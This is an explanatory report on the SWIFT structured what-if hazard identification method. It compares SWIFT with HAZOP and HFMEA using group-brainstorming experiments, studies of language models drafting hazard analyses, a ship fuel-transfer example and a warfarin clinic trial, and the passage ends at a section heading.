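A SWIFT leader may take part in the discussion, so the leader's own knowledge and opinions affect the result. The ministry believes that a leader who knows the system well can make the study better and faster, but says the leader should be trained in running SWIFT studies, must not dominate, and must take care not to unduly influence the outcome.

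These conditions are harder to meet than they look, because the leader chooses the sections, writes the checklist, decides when a category is finished, and can change the order in which the team answers its questions. A leader with strong opinions about the system can therefore steer the study without silencing anyone. For example, a leader who believes that the hoses are sound may write a short checklist on hoses and sincerely feel that the team has covered them. An outsider is a safer choice of leader than someone who helped design the system, even if the outsider needs more things explained.

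Ward and colleagues write that SWIFT "relies heavily on advanced facilitation skills" and that teams can miss or over-simplify complex hazards. An inexperienced leader can read out nine headings, but it takes more skill to notice when an operator starts a sentence and gives up, or when the team accepts "the crew would notice" as a safeguard without asking how. According to ASEMS, the success of HAZOP also depends on the leader and on what the team knows.

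A separate recorder leaves the leader free to watch for such things. Under the ministry's rules, the recorder may also ask questions. They have a particular reason to, because they must fit each consequence into one line of a log sheet and soon find out whether the team has agreed on one.

The ministry's minimum team of technical experts and operators may not be enough. Ward and colleagues' form for planning hospital assessments lists the people whose knowledge the organisers may need, starting with patients. A patient may be the only person who has seen every stage of a discharge. For the fuel transfer, the equivalent would be someone from the receiving ship, whose tank overflows if the tanker's crew pumps too much.

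### Do groups think of more questions than individuals?

SWIFT relies on people thinking well together. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, though with general problems rather than hazards. In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four who talked together with "nominal" groups, in which four people worked alone for 12 minutes and the researchers pooled their ideas and removed duplicates. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas.

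Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18, and the other four, which all used groups of only two people, showed no difference. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen, aged 15 to 17, had 15 minutes to suggest ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone. The researchers told some boys that individuals' results would be compared, and others that only the pooled total would count. If the groups did worse only because members left the work to others, individual assessment should have closed the gap.

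| How they worked | What the researchers said they would assess | Different ideas per four people | Good ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Each person | 32 | 3 |
| Together | The pooled total | 24 | 2 |
| Alone | Each person | 84 | 13 |
| Alone | The pooled total | 65 | 6 |

Individual assessment helped a little, but working alone made far more difference. An idea counted as good if raters gave it the top mark for originality or feasibility and at least the second-best mark for the other. Each figure is an average over only three groups, so the exact ratios are unreliable, though the direction agrees with most earlier experiments.

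In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and others that a psychology class would later watch them on video. Students in both conditions averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who expected no audience. The third experiment, however, cast doubt on whether fear of judgement explains most of the difference between groups and individuals.

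The fourth experiment traced most of the loss to turn-taking, which psychologists call production blocking. Only one member of a group can speak at a time, and while the others wait, they may forget an idea, decide it is no longer relevant, or be distracted by what they hear. Lack of time was probably not the cause, since groups in the first experiment had voiced more than 90 per cent of their ideas within 10 to 12 of their 15 minutes. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later simulated the wait with individuals at computer terminals to test whether the delay itself interferes with thinking. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, a review of this work, also names blocking as the main cause.

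Diehl and Stroebe discuss several older results that bear on SWIFT. One study compared groups of five, seven and nine and found that the larger groups fell further behind nominal groups; a SWIFT team has four to eight members. In another, groups produced the fewest ideas when every member believed that all the others were experts, and a SWIFT team consists of experts by design. A third study found that groups produced more ideas when members had to speak in a fixed order and say "pass" if they had nothing to add.

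The usual SWIFT procedure deals with only part of this. Because the team collects its questions before answering them, long discussions don't interrupt the questioning, but people must still wait to speak. Instead, everyone could write down questions alone for a few minutes at the start of each category, then read them out in turn. This would take little time and would give a junior operator's questions the same standing as the chief engineer's. Stroebe and Diehl found that even the best remedies for blocking only brought people in groups up to the level they would have reached alone. They blame an "illusion of group effectivity" for the persistent belief that discussion is a good way to produce ideas.

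The workshop can still be useful. The experiments mostly counted ideas, and the participants in Tübingen were students with similar backgrounds. A marine engineer and a captain know different things, so one may raise a hazard that the other would never have considered. The team also has to work out consequences and judge safeguards, which requires people to correct one another. The findings support having participants write the questions silently and then discuss the answers as a group.

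### Language models as a source of questions

A language model, a program such as ChatGPT that is trained on a very large amount of text to generate new text, can generate suggestions without taking turns. Several research groups have recently used such models to draft hazard studies, mostly HAZOPs.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same instructions. Each model wrote complete HAZOP worksheets, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. This is probably because a row can use an expert's vocabulary and still connect a cause to a consequence that would not follow from it.

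Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the top of the range for validity, a worksheet of that length would contain about 13 valid scenarios and 21 invalid ones. The models also strongly favoured procedures as safeguards, which is a weakness in practice because a burst fuel hose calls for a quick-closing valve more than another instruction to the crew. Neither the similarity score nor the share of valid scenarios measures coverage, since a model could match the experts' worksheet and miss whatever the experts missed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the rate of invalid scenarios may now be lower.

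Speed is the clearest advantage of using a language model. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They had few industrial HAZOPs to check it against, so they compared different versions of the system and asked experts for opinions. Checking 200 rows at two minutes each would take a team nearly seven hours. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, had a model draft a HAZOP of a portable water production system and also relied on expert reviewers. They conclude that such tools can help with the early stages but that some parts of the work still need caution.

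Results with other methods are similar. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions in a diagram of a system's controllers and what they control. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT in an STPA of automatic emergency braking and of electricity demand management. They concluded that ChatGPT without human intervention may be inadequate because it is unreliable. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found weaknesses in the STPA work of both ChatGPT and Gemini, although ChatGPT generally did better.

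Drafting a whole study is harder than suggesting questions for a team to judge. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, a web application closer to the second task. Users enter the equipment, chemicals and operating conditions of a node, and the application returns past incidents with questions about how to prevent them, questions the chair can use as prompts, and a partly completed HAZOP table.

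In a SWIFT study, the model's questions would be more useful than its table. A false question wastes about a minute of the team's time, while a completed row may lead people to accept its answer. The reason for using the checklist after free questioning also applies here, perhaps more strongly, because a fluent table can look finished. A leader could run the model while the team writes silently, and read out its questions only after the team's own.

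Some designers have instead given the model part of the facilitator's job. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* rejects simply asking a model to "list hazards", partly because the output often lacks a consistent structure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) sets out rules for a model that carries out STPA with an engineer. After each stage, the model must ask what to add, remove or explain further. It must also name areas where it may have missed hazards, ask about anything unclear in the system description, and confirm the scope before moving to a new area. A good SWIFT leader does much the same by asking whether "anything else" has come to mind. A model following these rules can still only prompt the engineer using it, so an engineer working alone with it gets no input from the captain, the chemist or the patient.

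## How does its coverage compare with that of HAZOP?

Most of the questions in a HAZOP come from guidewords, while a SWIFT team has to think of its own. Engineers therefore generally expect HAZOP to find more hazards, but they base this more on professional judgement than on measurement.

### How HAZOP generates its questions

A HAZOP team lists possible deviations by combining every guideword with every parameter at every node. For example, combining "more" with "temperature" produces high temperature. The U.S. Department of Energy's handbook for its contractors, *Chemical Process Hazards Analysis* (2004), gives seven guidewords (none of, more of, less of, part of, as well as, reverse, and other than) and 16 typical parameters, including flow, pressure, level, time and location.

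A small design with 10 nodes, 5 parameters at each node and 6 guidewords has 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 combinations of node, parameter and guideword. Many of them are meaningless, such as reverse temperature. The department's 7 guidewords and 16 parameters could form 112 pairs, but its sample list contains only about 44 deviations, or roughly 40 per cent. At that rate, the small design would have about 120 deviations worth discussing.

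A SWIFT leader might treat the whole design as one section, as DNV does with a reactor and the equipment around it. The team would then go through ten categories, and if it thought of ten questions in each, it would answer about 100, which isn't far short of 120. The more important difference is that the HAZOP team's 300 combinations exist before the meeting, so even a distracted team still gets to "more level". In the SWIFT, only the ten headings and the checklists exist beforehand, and the team has to think of the rest.

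The record of a HAZOP is also easier to check. A reviewer can go through the combinations and see, for example, that nobody considered high pressure at the fourth node. The UK Ministry of Defence lists the lack of such a structure as a disadvantage of SWIFT because it makes oversights hard to detect.

But guidewords supply only the deviation, and the team still has to think of its causes. A team that reaches "more level" may record a stuck valve as a cause and never consider a misread gauge.

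The count also depends on how the leader draws the nodes. In a Department of Energy example, the leader could divide a system that adds chlorine to cooling water into one, two or three nodes. With 5 parameters and 6 guidewords, the same equipment would have 30 combinations as one node and 90 as three. The department warns that a team may miss deviations if its nodes are too large, and that the study becomes tedious if they are too small. The consultancy Primatech expects different divisions of a plant to give equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proven this empirically.

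### Both methods on the same equipment

ASEMS has a sample HAZOP log sheet for the same operation as the ministry's SWIFT log sheet, a fuel transfer between two ships. The table compares the two log sheets.

| What could go wrong | In the SWIFT sheet? | In the HAZOP sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| The hose bursts | Yes | Yes, under "more flow" |
| The ships collide in a heavy sea | Yes | No |
| The operator connects the hose to the wrong tank | Yes | No |
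| The pump casing cracks in cold weather | Yes | No |
| A ship has to manoeuvre suddenly | Yes | No |
| The valve before the pump is closed, so the pump runs dry | No | Yes, under "no flow" |
| The valve after the pump is closed, so the pump overheats | No | Yes, under "no flow" |
| The line or filter blocks | No | Yes, under "no flow" |
| Fuel siphons back when the crew disconnects the hose | No | Yes, under "reverse flow" |
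| The crew keeps pumping after the tank is full | No | No |

Each sheet has five entries, and only the burst hose appears on both. The SWIFT entries mostly concern the surroundings and what people do, while the HAZOP entries concern what happens to the fuel inside the pipe. For the burst hose, the SWIFT sheet recommends powered valves to cut off the fuel, while the HAZOP sheet recommends spill-response procedures and a review of the fire-fighting equipment. Both sheets are teaching examples, so they show where each method directs attention but not how many hazards a real team would find with either.

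Like the SWIFT sheet, the HAZOP sheet omits the case where the pump keeps running after the tank is full. "More level" should lead to this case, but the node contains the hose, pump, filter and valves, not the receiving tank. The sample also applies its guidewords only to flow. Applying "more" to time would have raised the same problem, since pumping for too long is a deviation of the transfer itself.

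If the leader makes the receiving tank a second node, a short HAZOP of it might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | The crew pumps for too long; the tank already held fuel; someone misreads the level | Fuel overflows, with possible fire and pollution | The crew measures the level by hand and stops the pump by hand |
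| Less level | The crew stops too early; the tank leaks | The ship sails with too little fuel | The crew measures the level by hand |
| More pressure | A blocked vent traps air as the tank fills | The tank could be damaged | None listed |
| Other than the intended composition | The tanker delivers the wrong fuel | The engines could fail | None listed |

The first row prompts the team to question the 40-minute filling time, which assumes an empty tank. A tank that already holds 12,000 litres fills in 16 minutes. If the crew relies on the 40-minute figure, it will pump for 24 minutes too long and spill 12,000 litres.

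The row also shows a weakness in the safeguards. The crew measures the level on the receiving ship, but the button that stops the pump is on the tanker, about 50 metres away. Every minute it takes to get a message across adds 500 litres to the spill. Someone on the receiving ship could close the valve there, but the pump would then run against a closed line, which the sample HAZOP lists as a cause of overheating and leaks. A team that saw this would probably recommend a high-level alarm that stops the pump automatically.

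A SWIFT team could find the same problem under operating errors, and the ministry's sheet comes close, since it lists an overfilled tank as the consequence of connecting to the wrong tank. The safety alert *Overfill of Helifuel Tank and Subsequent Ignition* describes such an accident, in which an inaccurate level gauge led the crew to overfill a tank during a non-routine transfer of aviation fuel. About 0.57 kg of fuel escaped through an open vent, landed on hot turbine exhaust pipework and burned briefly.

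The Department of Energy's handbook contains another pair of partial examples, for a system that supplies hydrogen fluoride, a toxic and corrosive chemical, from cylinders. The what-if analysis has eight questions, including what happens if a cylinder corrodes through or the supplier delivers the wrong material. Going through a checklist afterwards adds two more, including what happens if the relief valve sticks shut, which could rupture a cylinder and kill someone.

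The HAZOP covers only the supply line, but it includes a sequence of events missing from both earlier lists. A partly closed valve could make the liquid vaporise rapidly and open the pressure relief. If a second valve is open at the time, the gas goes into the storage area, where people may be working, instead of up the stack. But the department's table for the line has no row for the wrong material, because it uses only four of the seven guidewords and omits "other than", which would have covered it.

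### What handbooks say about thoroughness and time

Most published comparisons of the two methods are practitioners' judgements. For example, the Department of Energy considers what-if analysis usually less detailed, systematic and thorough than HAZOP or FMEA, the Ministry of Defence considers HAZOP more rigorous than SWIFT, and ABS advises preferring HAZOP where experience is limited.

Nolan (1994), in *Application of HAZOP and What-If Safety Review*, gives the most specific reasons. Nolan, a risk engineer at Occidental Petroleum, thought that a what-if review usually can't be relied on to identify unrecognised hazards. One of his concerns was that reviewers' experience may be out of date. Someone who has spent 25 or 30 years with older control systems may ask good questions about relays but poor ones about the computers that replaced them. He listed speed, flexibility and the lower level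 of skill required as advantages of what-if analysis. He noted that a HAZOP team may spend time on unimportant issues because it has to apply the same standard list everywhere.

The 1992 AIChE handbook that the EPA used for its estimates also gives times for small systems. The Department of Energy reproduces them:

| Method | Preparation | Team meetings | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain what-if analysis | 4–8 hours | 4–8 hours | 1–2 days |
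| What-if/checklist analysis | 6–12 hours | 6–12 hours | 4–8 hours |
| HAZOP | 8–12 hours | 1–3 days | 2–6 days |

The figure of four to eight hours for plain what-if meetings fits the rest of the table better than the EPA's one to three days, so the EPA may have copied the wrong entry. It is still strange that adding a checklist reduces the time needed to write up the results.

If Nolan's minimum team of five meets for six hours a day, what-if/checklist analysis takes 30 to 60 person-hours of meetings and a HAZOP takes 30 to 90. The larger difference is in the write-up, which takes the scribe and leader up to a day for what-if/checklist analysis and two to six days for a HAZOP. One result of the extra work is a detailed record that a reviewer can check.

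### A comparison at three oil and gas facilities

In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared actual HAZOPs of three Canadian and other oil and gas facilities with a method called Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM).

 

MacGregor, a consulting engineer, promotes a method called PFFM. An analyst follows the flow through the plant, imagines each component failing or each operator making a mistake, and writes the causes into the worksheet before the team meets. PFFM goes component by component and is closer to FMEA than to SWIFT, although MacGregor calls it a structured what-if examination.

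| Facility | Causes listed in the HAZOP | Causes listed with PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil facility | 62 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Delayed coking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products and coke | 688 | 1,470 |

The coking unit is the best test, because a full team carried out each review and only one operator took part in both. After MacGregor removed the causes that both teams had listed, 1,024 remained from PFFM and 95 from the HAZOP. Those 95 led to 27 recommendations, so a company that used only PFFM would also have missed useful findings.

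At the other two facilities, no PFFM team met, and MacGregor compared the results of a HAZOP meeting with a worksheet prepared from drawings. The HAZOP teams there raised points that the drawings could not show, such as the location of equipment and the risk of forest fires.

The difference between the methods is smaller than the gap suggests, for several reasons. Two of the HAZOPs left out fire, and one ignored abnormal pressures and temperatures in the incoming streams, although the guidewords should have prompted both. PFFM for the coking unit also included on-site checks of valve positions, while the HAZOP team relied on the drawings. Finally, a count of causes doesn't measure coverage, since many of the causes may be minor.

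The time saving is also uncertain. The HAZOP of the coking unit took 12 days of meetings, and MacGregor estimates that PFFM took 10.1 days on the same scope. PFFM also covered extra equipment in 1.9 days, which would bring its total to 12 days, but MacGregor gives the total as 13. If 13 is right, PFFM saved less than one day on the same scope. Neither figure includes the time the analyst spent preparing the worksheet.

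MacGregor also estimates that one facilitator's HAZOPs could leave about 32 serious hazards unidentified each year. That figure depends on guesses that 10 per cent of the missed causes could lead to a release and that 10 per cent of those lack adequate safeguards.

The comparison shows that a HAZOP team can work through its nodes and still miss a great deal. It provides little evidence about SWIFT, whose teams look at larger sections and don't begin with a list of every component.

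### Checking HAZOP against other analyses and real accidents

In 1985, Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish doctoral dissertation, tested HAZOP in three ways. He had analysts study the same object independently, compared HAZOP's results with those of other methods, and compared them with actual accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, summarise his figures:

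- Independent analysts agreed completely on the hazards in only one of three studies. Agreement fell as low as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted deviations and lasting conditions that contribute to accidents.
- HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards that the analyses together had found and that HAZOP is designed to look for.
- HAZOP found 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

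The 89 per cent figure overstates coverage as this report defines it, because it leaves out hazards of kinds that HAZOP doesn't look for. The 71 per cent figure is closer to what a plant manager would want to know, though accidents reveal only some of a plant's hazards. Caseley and his co-authors also mention a case in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged which contributing factors in each incident HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. The methods would have identified 55 per cent of the factors overall, including 66 per cent of physical factors, 49 per cent of human ones, and 33 per cent of those involving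 management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

These percentages are pooled across the four methods, so they don't measure HAZOP alone. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of what a team would have found. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong, which may have made some of the factors look easier to find than they were.

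Neither Finnish study included what-if analysis or SWIFT, so they give a rough measure of coverage for HAZOP but none for the other two methods. Researchers have tested SWIFT in hospitals, but they compared it with HFMEA, not HAZOP. If the weak results for human and management factors also hold for HAZOP, a SWIFT team that has a whole category for operating errors might do better on those factors, but that is a guess.

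Danish researchers also checked analyses by following a plant after the study. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was while a chemical plant was being built and then operated. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, repeated their analysis at several stages of a plant's design, construction and operation, and assessed the work's costs and quality. Following a plant takes years, but its problems can show what the analysts missed, without anyone having to guess what a team would have said.

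More recent evidence also suggests that HAZOP results depend on the team, which ICI had hoped to avoid. According to *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019), teams studying nominally identical processes may differ in their methods and estimates of likelihood and consequences, and their recommendations may differ even after allowing for this. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute reports a much smaller gap, with two teams each missing 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. This is the firm's own account of a single comparison. Teams with similar training could also overlook the same scenarios, which would not show up in such a comparison.

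MacGregor cites a 2009 paper by Kaszniak on 21 serious US accidents that killed 39 people between 1998 and 2008. The most common shortcoming was that the hazard review had failed to identify a credible cause. MacGregor treats this as a failure of HAZOP, on the grounds that US companies use HAZOP almost universally. But Nolan estimated in 1994 that HAZOP and what-if reviews together made up as much as 80 per cent of a company's hazard analyses, so some of the failed reviews may have been what-if analyses.

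### Criticisms of HAZOP

The Process Improvement Institute's main complaint is that HAZOP teams skip start-up, shutdown and other non-continuous operation. It claims that more than 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited have this gap, and it considers every other limitation small in comparison. The firm has a commercial interest in finding faults with other people's studies, but the extra work involved makes the claim plausible. If the small design with 300 combinations had six operating steps and the team studied each one separately, it would have 1,800 combinations to consider. ASEMS describes studying each step in this way as very repetitive but necessary for completeness.

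In the fuel transfer, the siphoning hazard exists only while the crew disconnects the hose, so a team that considered only steady pumping would have no reason to think of it. A SWIFT team can work through the steps of a procedure with fewer prompts than a HAZOP team, but it may examine each step less closely.

Some causes affect several nodes at once. A power failure, for example, can stop several pumps and shut off electric heating. MacGregor found that HAZOP teams sometimes assumed they had covered a power failure because they had considered each pump separately, which misses the combined effect. DNV's version of SWIFT has a separate category for utility failures, so its teams at least have to ask about them.

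Guides disagree about how well HAZOP deals with combinations of failures. ASEMS says that HAZOP focuses on single failures and that some combinations call for fault tree analysis. Nolan lists the ability to analyse combinations as an advantage of both HAZOP and what-if analysis. Both guides can be right, because a HAZOP team may follow a sequence of failures if somebody suggests it, but no guideword requires it.

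Fatigue is another problem. The Department of Energy describes HAZOP sessions as intensive and tiring and recommends no more than three consecutive days. In MacGregor's heavy oil study, the HAZOP team listed 96 and 115 per cent as many causes as PFFM at the first two nodes, but only 39 and 20 per cent at the last two. MacGregor suggests that the team was tired, short of time or both. The figures in the gas well study, 46, 44, 63 and 90 per cent, don't show this decline. SWIFT meetings can be tiring too, but they are usually shorter.

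Primatech argues that HAZOP is an indirect way to find major accidents, because teams have to consider many parameters and cover smooth operation as well as safety. It reports that its own method, which goes directly to the causes of hazardous releases, generally finds more major scenarios, though this is a consultancy's claim about a method it developed. HAZOP also typically leaves out some hazards. The Department of Energy's examples are workplace dangers such as hot surfaces and rotating equipment, and long-term ones such as noise. The ministry's SWIFT checklist does include noise, along with dust and chronic injuries.

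In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) says that HAZOP has developed into many forms its inventors did not intend. He recommends a new approach and encourages users to develop their own variations because processes are becoming smaller, more varied and less steady. HAZOP is easiest to apply to a continuous process with a known steady state, where "more" and "less" have an obvious meaning.

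Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has a more fundamental objection. She argues that the older methods treat an accident as a chain of events that begins with a failure, but that many accidents happen when every component works as designed and the components interact badly. Better guidewords would not answer this objection, because it concerns the theory of accidents behind the methods.

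HAZOP is less likely than FMEA to miss hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because a HAZOP team starts with a deviation from the stated design intent rather than with a broken part. A tank can be overfilled, for example, while the pump, hose and valves all work perfectly. But if the design intent itself is wrong, the guidewords may not reveal the error.

The team also has to think of the reasons for a deviation, which may lie in how people share control. Suppose the tanker's crew expects the receiving ship to call when the tank is nearly full, while the receiving crew expects the tanker to stop after the agreed amount. "More level" prompts the team to consider an overflow, but no guideword points to this misunderstanding. In an STPA, the analysts would draw the person who measures the level and the person who controls the pump as separate parts of the system, then ask how the person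 controlling the pump knows when to stop.

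## What was found when SWIFT was tested in healthcare?

Healthcare researchers ran the only published test that compared SWIFT with another method, HFMEA, by counting what each one found. The test involved ten people and one clinic, so its figures should be treated with caution.

### The evidence before 2014

Several years earlier, the Department of Health had called for proposals to compare hazard analysis methods by experiment, and it funded the Cambridge-led project by Ward and colleagues. The team dropped the experiment because healthcare settings differ in too many ways and they could not control conditions in them. With their steering committee's approval, they built the toolkit instead and tried it out with staff.

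They also searched four healthcare databases in 2008 for reports on nine methods. They found 38 published uses that met their criteria, of which 25 concerned FMEA or its variants. Only one concerned SWIFT, and they found it outside the main search. None of the 38 compared one method with another. None described its method as unhelpful, which suggests that teams seldom publish disappointing results.

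Card and colleagues included a systematic review of SWIFT in their 2012 paper and described the evidence as limited. It appeared to show that healthcare workers find the technique credible and easy to learn and use. Staff approval matters because busy staff will abandon a method they dislike, but it doesn't establish how many hazards a team finds. In an interview, *A new way to figure out what went wrong* (2012), Card argued that nothing indicated that the extra time spent on FMEA led to better results. There was also no evidence that it didn't, because no comparison of the two methods had been published.

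### One clinic, two workshops

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, made the comparison at a service in north central London that looks after patients on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, so patients come in about every six to eight weeks for a blood test. The test measures the international normalised ratio (INR), which shows how slowly the blood clots. Pharmacists run the clinics and set each patient's dose.

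The researchers formed two groups, each with three pharmacists, one administrative assistant and one software developer. No one had used either method before, and no one took part in both workshops. The same two experienced facilitators led both workshops on the same day, starting with SWIFT. Both groups used the same task diagram, which an earlier study had produced from interviews, observation and documents. It divided the clinic's work into seven steps, from obtaining the list of patients to concluding the appointment.

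In the two-hour SWIFT workshop, the facilitators asked what would happen if each step went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the patient list, and then asked about the effects. The group ranked its risks by severity and chose the three it considered most important.

The HFMEA group went through the same steps and listed how each could fail and why. It scored every failure from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, then used a standard matrix to turn the two scores into a colour from green to red. For amber and red failures, the group used a decision tree to determine whether to proceed to a fuller analysis. The process took six hours, including half an hour for lunch.

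The SWIFT procedure differed considerably from DNV's. The facilitators supplied the opening questions, and Potts and colleagues do not mention a list of categories or a checklist. Their results therefore apply mainly to the lighter version of SWIFT that hospitals tend to use.

### Why agreement served as the test

The ideal test of a hazard analysis is whether fewer patients come to harm afterwards. But a clinic changes in so many ways over a year that it would be very hard to isolate the effect of one workshop. The next best test would be to check each team's list against a complete list of the clinic's risks, but no such list exists.

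Potts and colleagues therefore tested convergent validity, meaning whether SWIFT and HFMEA produce similar lists of risks. Both methods aim to find all the significant risks in a service, so if their lists differ substantially, at least one method has failed.

This reasoning can show that hazards were missed, but not that all of them were found. Two groups working from the same diagram could produce identical lists and still miss every hazard the diagram left out. A mismatch between the lists doesn't show which group was at fault.

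### How far the two lists agreed

The SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 72. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently. At first they agreed only moderately on which risks matched (kappa 0.48, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

"Fail to identify need for physical examination" in the SWIFT list and "failure to consider physical examination" in the HFMEA list counted as a full match. The SWIFT group's concern about patients' transport needs partially matched the HFMEA group's wider concern about any special requirement. Sometimes one group split a risk that the other had kept whole, so the number of matches differs slightly depending on which list one starts from.

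| Step | SWIFT risks | Of these, HFMEA found fully / partly | HFMEA risks | Of these, SWIFT found fully / partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain patient list | 16 | 3 / 1 | 8 | 2 / 1 |
| Invite patient | 7 | 1 / 2 | 12 | 2 / 3 |
| Schedule appointment | 5 | 0 / 1 | 13 | 0 / 1 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 6 / 2 | 14 | 5 / 4 |
| Obtain INR | 5 | 4 / 1 | 5 | 4 / 0 |
| Decide dose and next appointment | 10 | 1 / 4 | 8 | 1 / 4 |
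| Conclude appointment | 5 | 2 / 0 | 12 | 2 / 1 |
| Total | 61 | 17 / 11 | 72 | 16 / 14 |

More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other (33 of 61 for SWIFT and 42 of 72 for HFMEA). Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate that the clinic might have about 190 risks in all.

The groups agreed most on the blood test, probably because a short technical task can fail in only a few familiar ways. They had no full matches on scheduling, where the possible failures are more varied. The SWIFT group listed 16 risks at the first step to the HFMEA group's eight, but only five at the last step to the HFMEA group's 12. The SWIFT group may have been running out of time by then.

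The SWIFT list's poor coverage of the HFMEA group's most serious risks is a bigger worry for anyone who relies on SWIFT. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks a red rating and a decision to proceed. None of these had a full match in the SWIFT list, five had a partial match and seven had none. The seven included losing track of patients who miss an appointment and failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

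Those figures probably overstate the gap a little. One of the seven was that staff could not correct wrong information in the record. The SWIFT group had chosen almost the same problem as one of its top three, that nobody can change an INR once someone has entered it. Another of the seven was documenting an incorrect dose, and the SWIFT group had listed "incorrect insertion of dose and duration" in the record. The researchers compared the lists step by step, which may explain why they counted neither pair as even a partial match. If both pairs counted as matches, SWIFT would have missed five of the 12.

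The HFMEA group did better at identifying the SWIFT group's priorities. It listed two of the top three, though it did not rate them as high risks. The third, failure or delay in referring a patient to the service, had no good match, but several of the HFMEA group's risks partly overlapped with it.

### What both workshops missed

Researchers and staff had already carried out root cause analyses, which trace an incident back to its causes. The service also had evidence about its risks from staff interviews, observations of the clinic at work and the minutes of the board that oversees clinical quality. Potts and colleagues compared all this evidence with the two lists, without counting matches, and found even less agreement than between the two workshops.

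The largest omission was communication with other health services, particularly general practitioners (GPs). The root cause analyses and observations had identified it as a key problem, yet it was largely absent from both lists. Several other subjects were missing or nearly so:

- the choice of coagulometer, the machine that measures clotting, and the checks on its accuracy;
- whether the rooms were suitable for a clinic;
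- hygiene and the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples;
- differences between the electronic record and the paper record that each patient carries.

The task diagram explains much of this, because it covered only the work under the service's direct control. But the root cause analyses and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arise when patients pass from one organisation to another. For example, a GP might prescribe an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin and not tell the clinic. The GP carries out none of the seven steps in the diagram. A team might identify this hazard from the step "obtain recent medical history", but it would probably record that the patient forgot to mention the antibiotic and recommend questioning patients more carefully.

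A diagram of steps also has no natural place for things that are present throughout, such as the room and the machine. Potts and colleagues suggest mapping the functions a service must fulfil instead of the tasks staff complete. DNV's categories might also have helped, since "equipment or instrumentation malfunction" covers the coagulometer. Nobody has tried them on this clinic.

The HFMEA group left out the general subject of patient understanding for a related reason. Earlier work had identified it as a central safety issue, and the group did raise it. They then "parked" it because it did not readily fit the structure of the process, and nobody returned to it. The group kept a narrower version of the concern, the red-rated risk about patients who don't understand a new dose, because it belonged to a particular step. The SWIFT group recorded nothing about patient understanding.

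The groups' membership probably mattered too. Neither group included a GP or a patient, the people best placed to describe what happens outside the clinic.

Potts and colleagues recommend that teams treat boundaries as "fuzzy" by recording any issue that seems out of scope and regularly reviewing these issues to see whether the scope should change. They also recommend justifying the scope with other evidence. For example, a facilitator could read the incident reports before drawing the diagram, and move the proposed boundary if the worst incidents began outside it.

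The one earlier SWIFT study that Ward and colleagues found suggests that a wider scope helps. Adedokun and Woods described a 2006 workshop on the anaesthetist's work before, during and after operations, with participants from hospitals, primary care, professional organisations and government. They identified 103 risks. Of the 30 recommendations that they expected to reduce risk most, only ten were mainly within the anaesthetists' control. A team drawn only from the anaesthetics department, with a diagram of its own work, could easily have missed much of the rest. However, covering the wider scope took more than 30 hours over five days.

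A later systematic review of risk assessment around surgery, *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, also includes one SWIFT study. That study identified 102 risks, so it may well be the same workshop. Its participants judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75 per cent of the total estimated risk. That total includes only risks they found and estimated themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the actual hazards SWIFT found.

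### Method or people?

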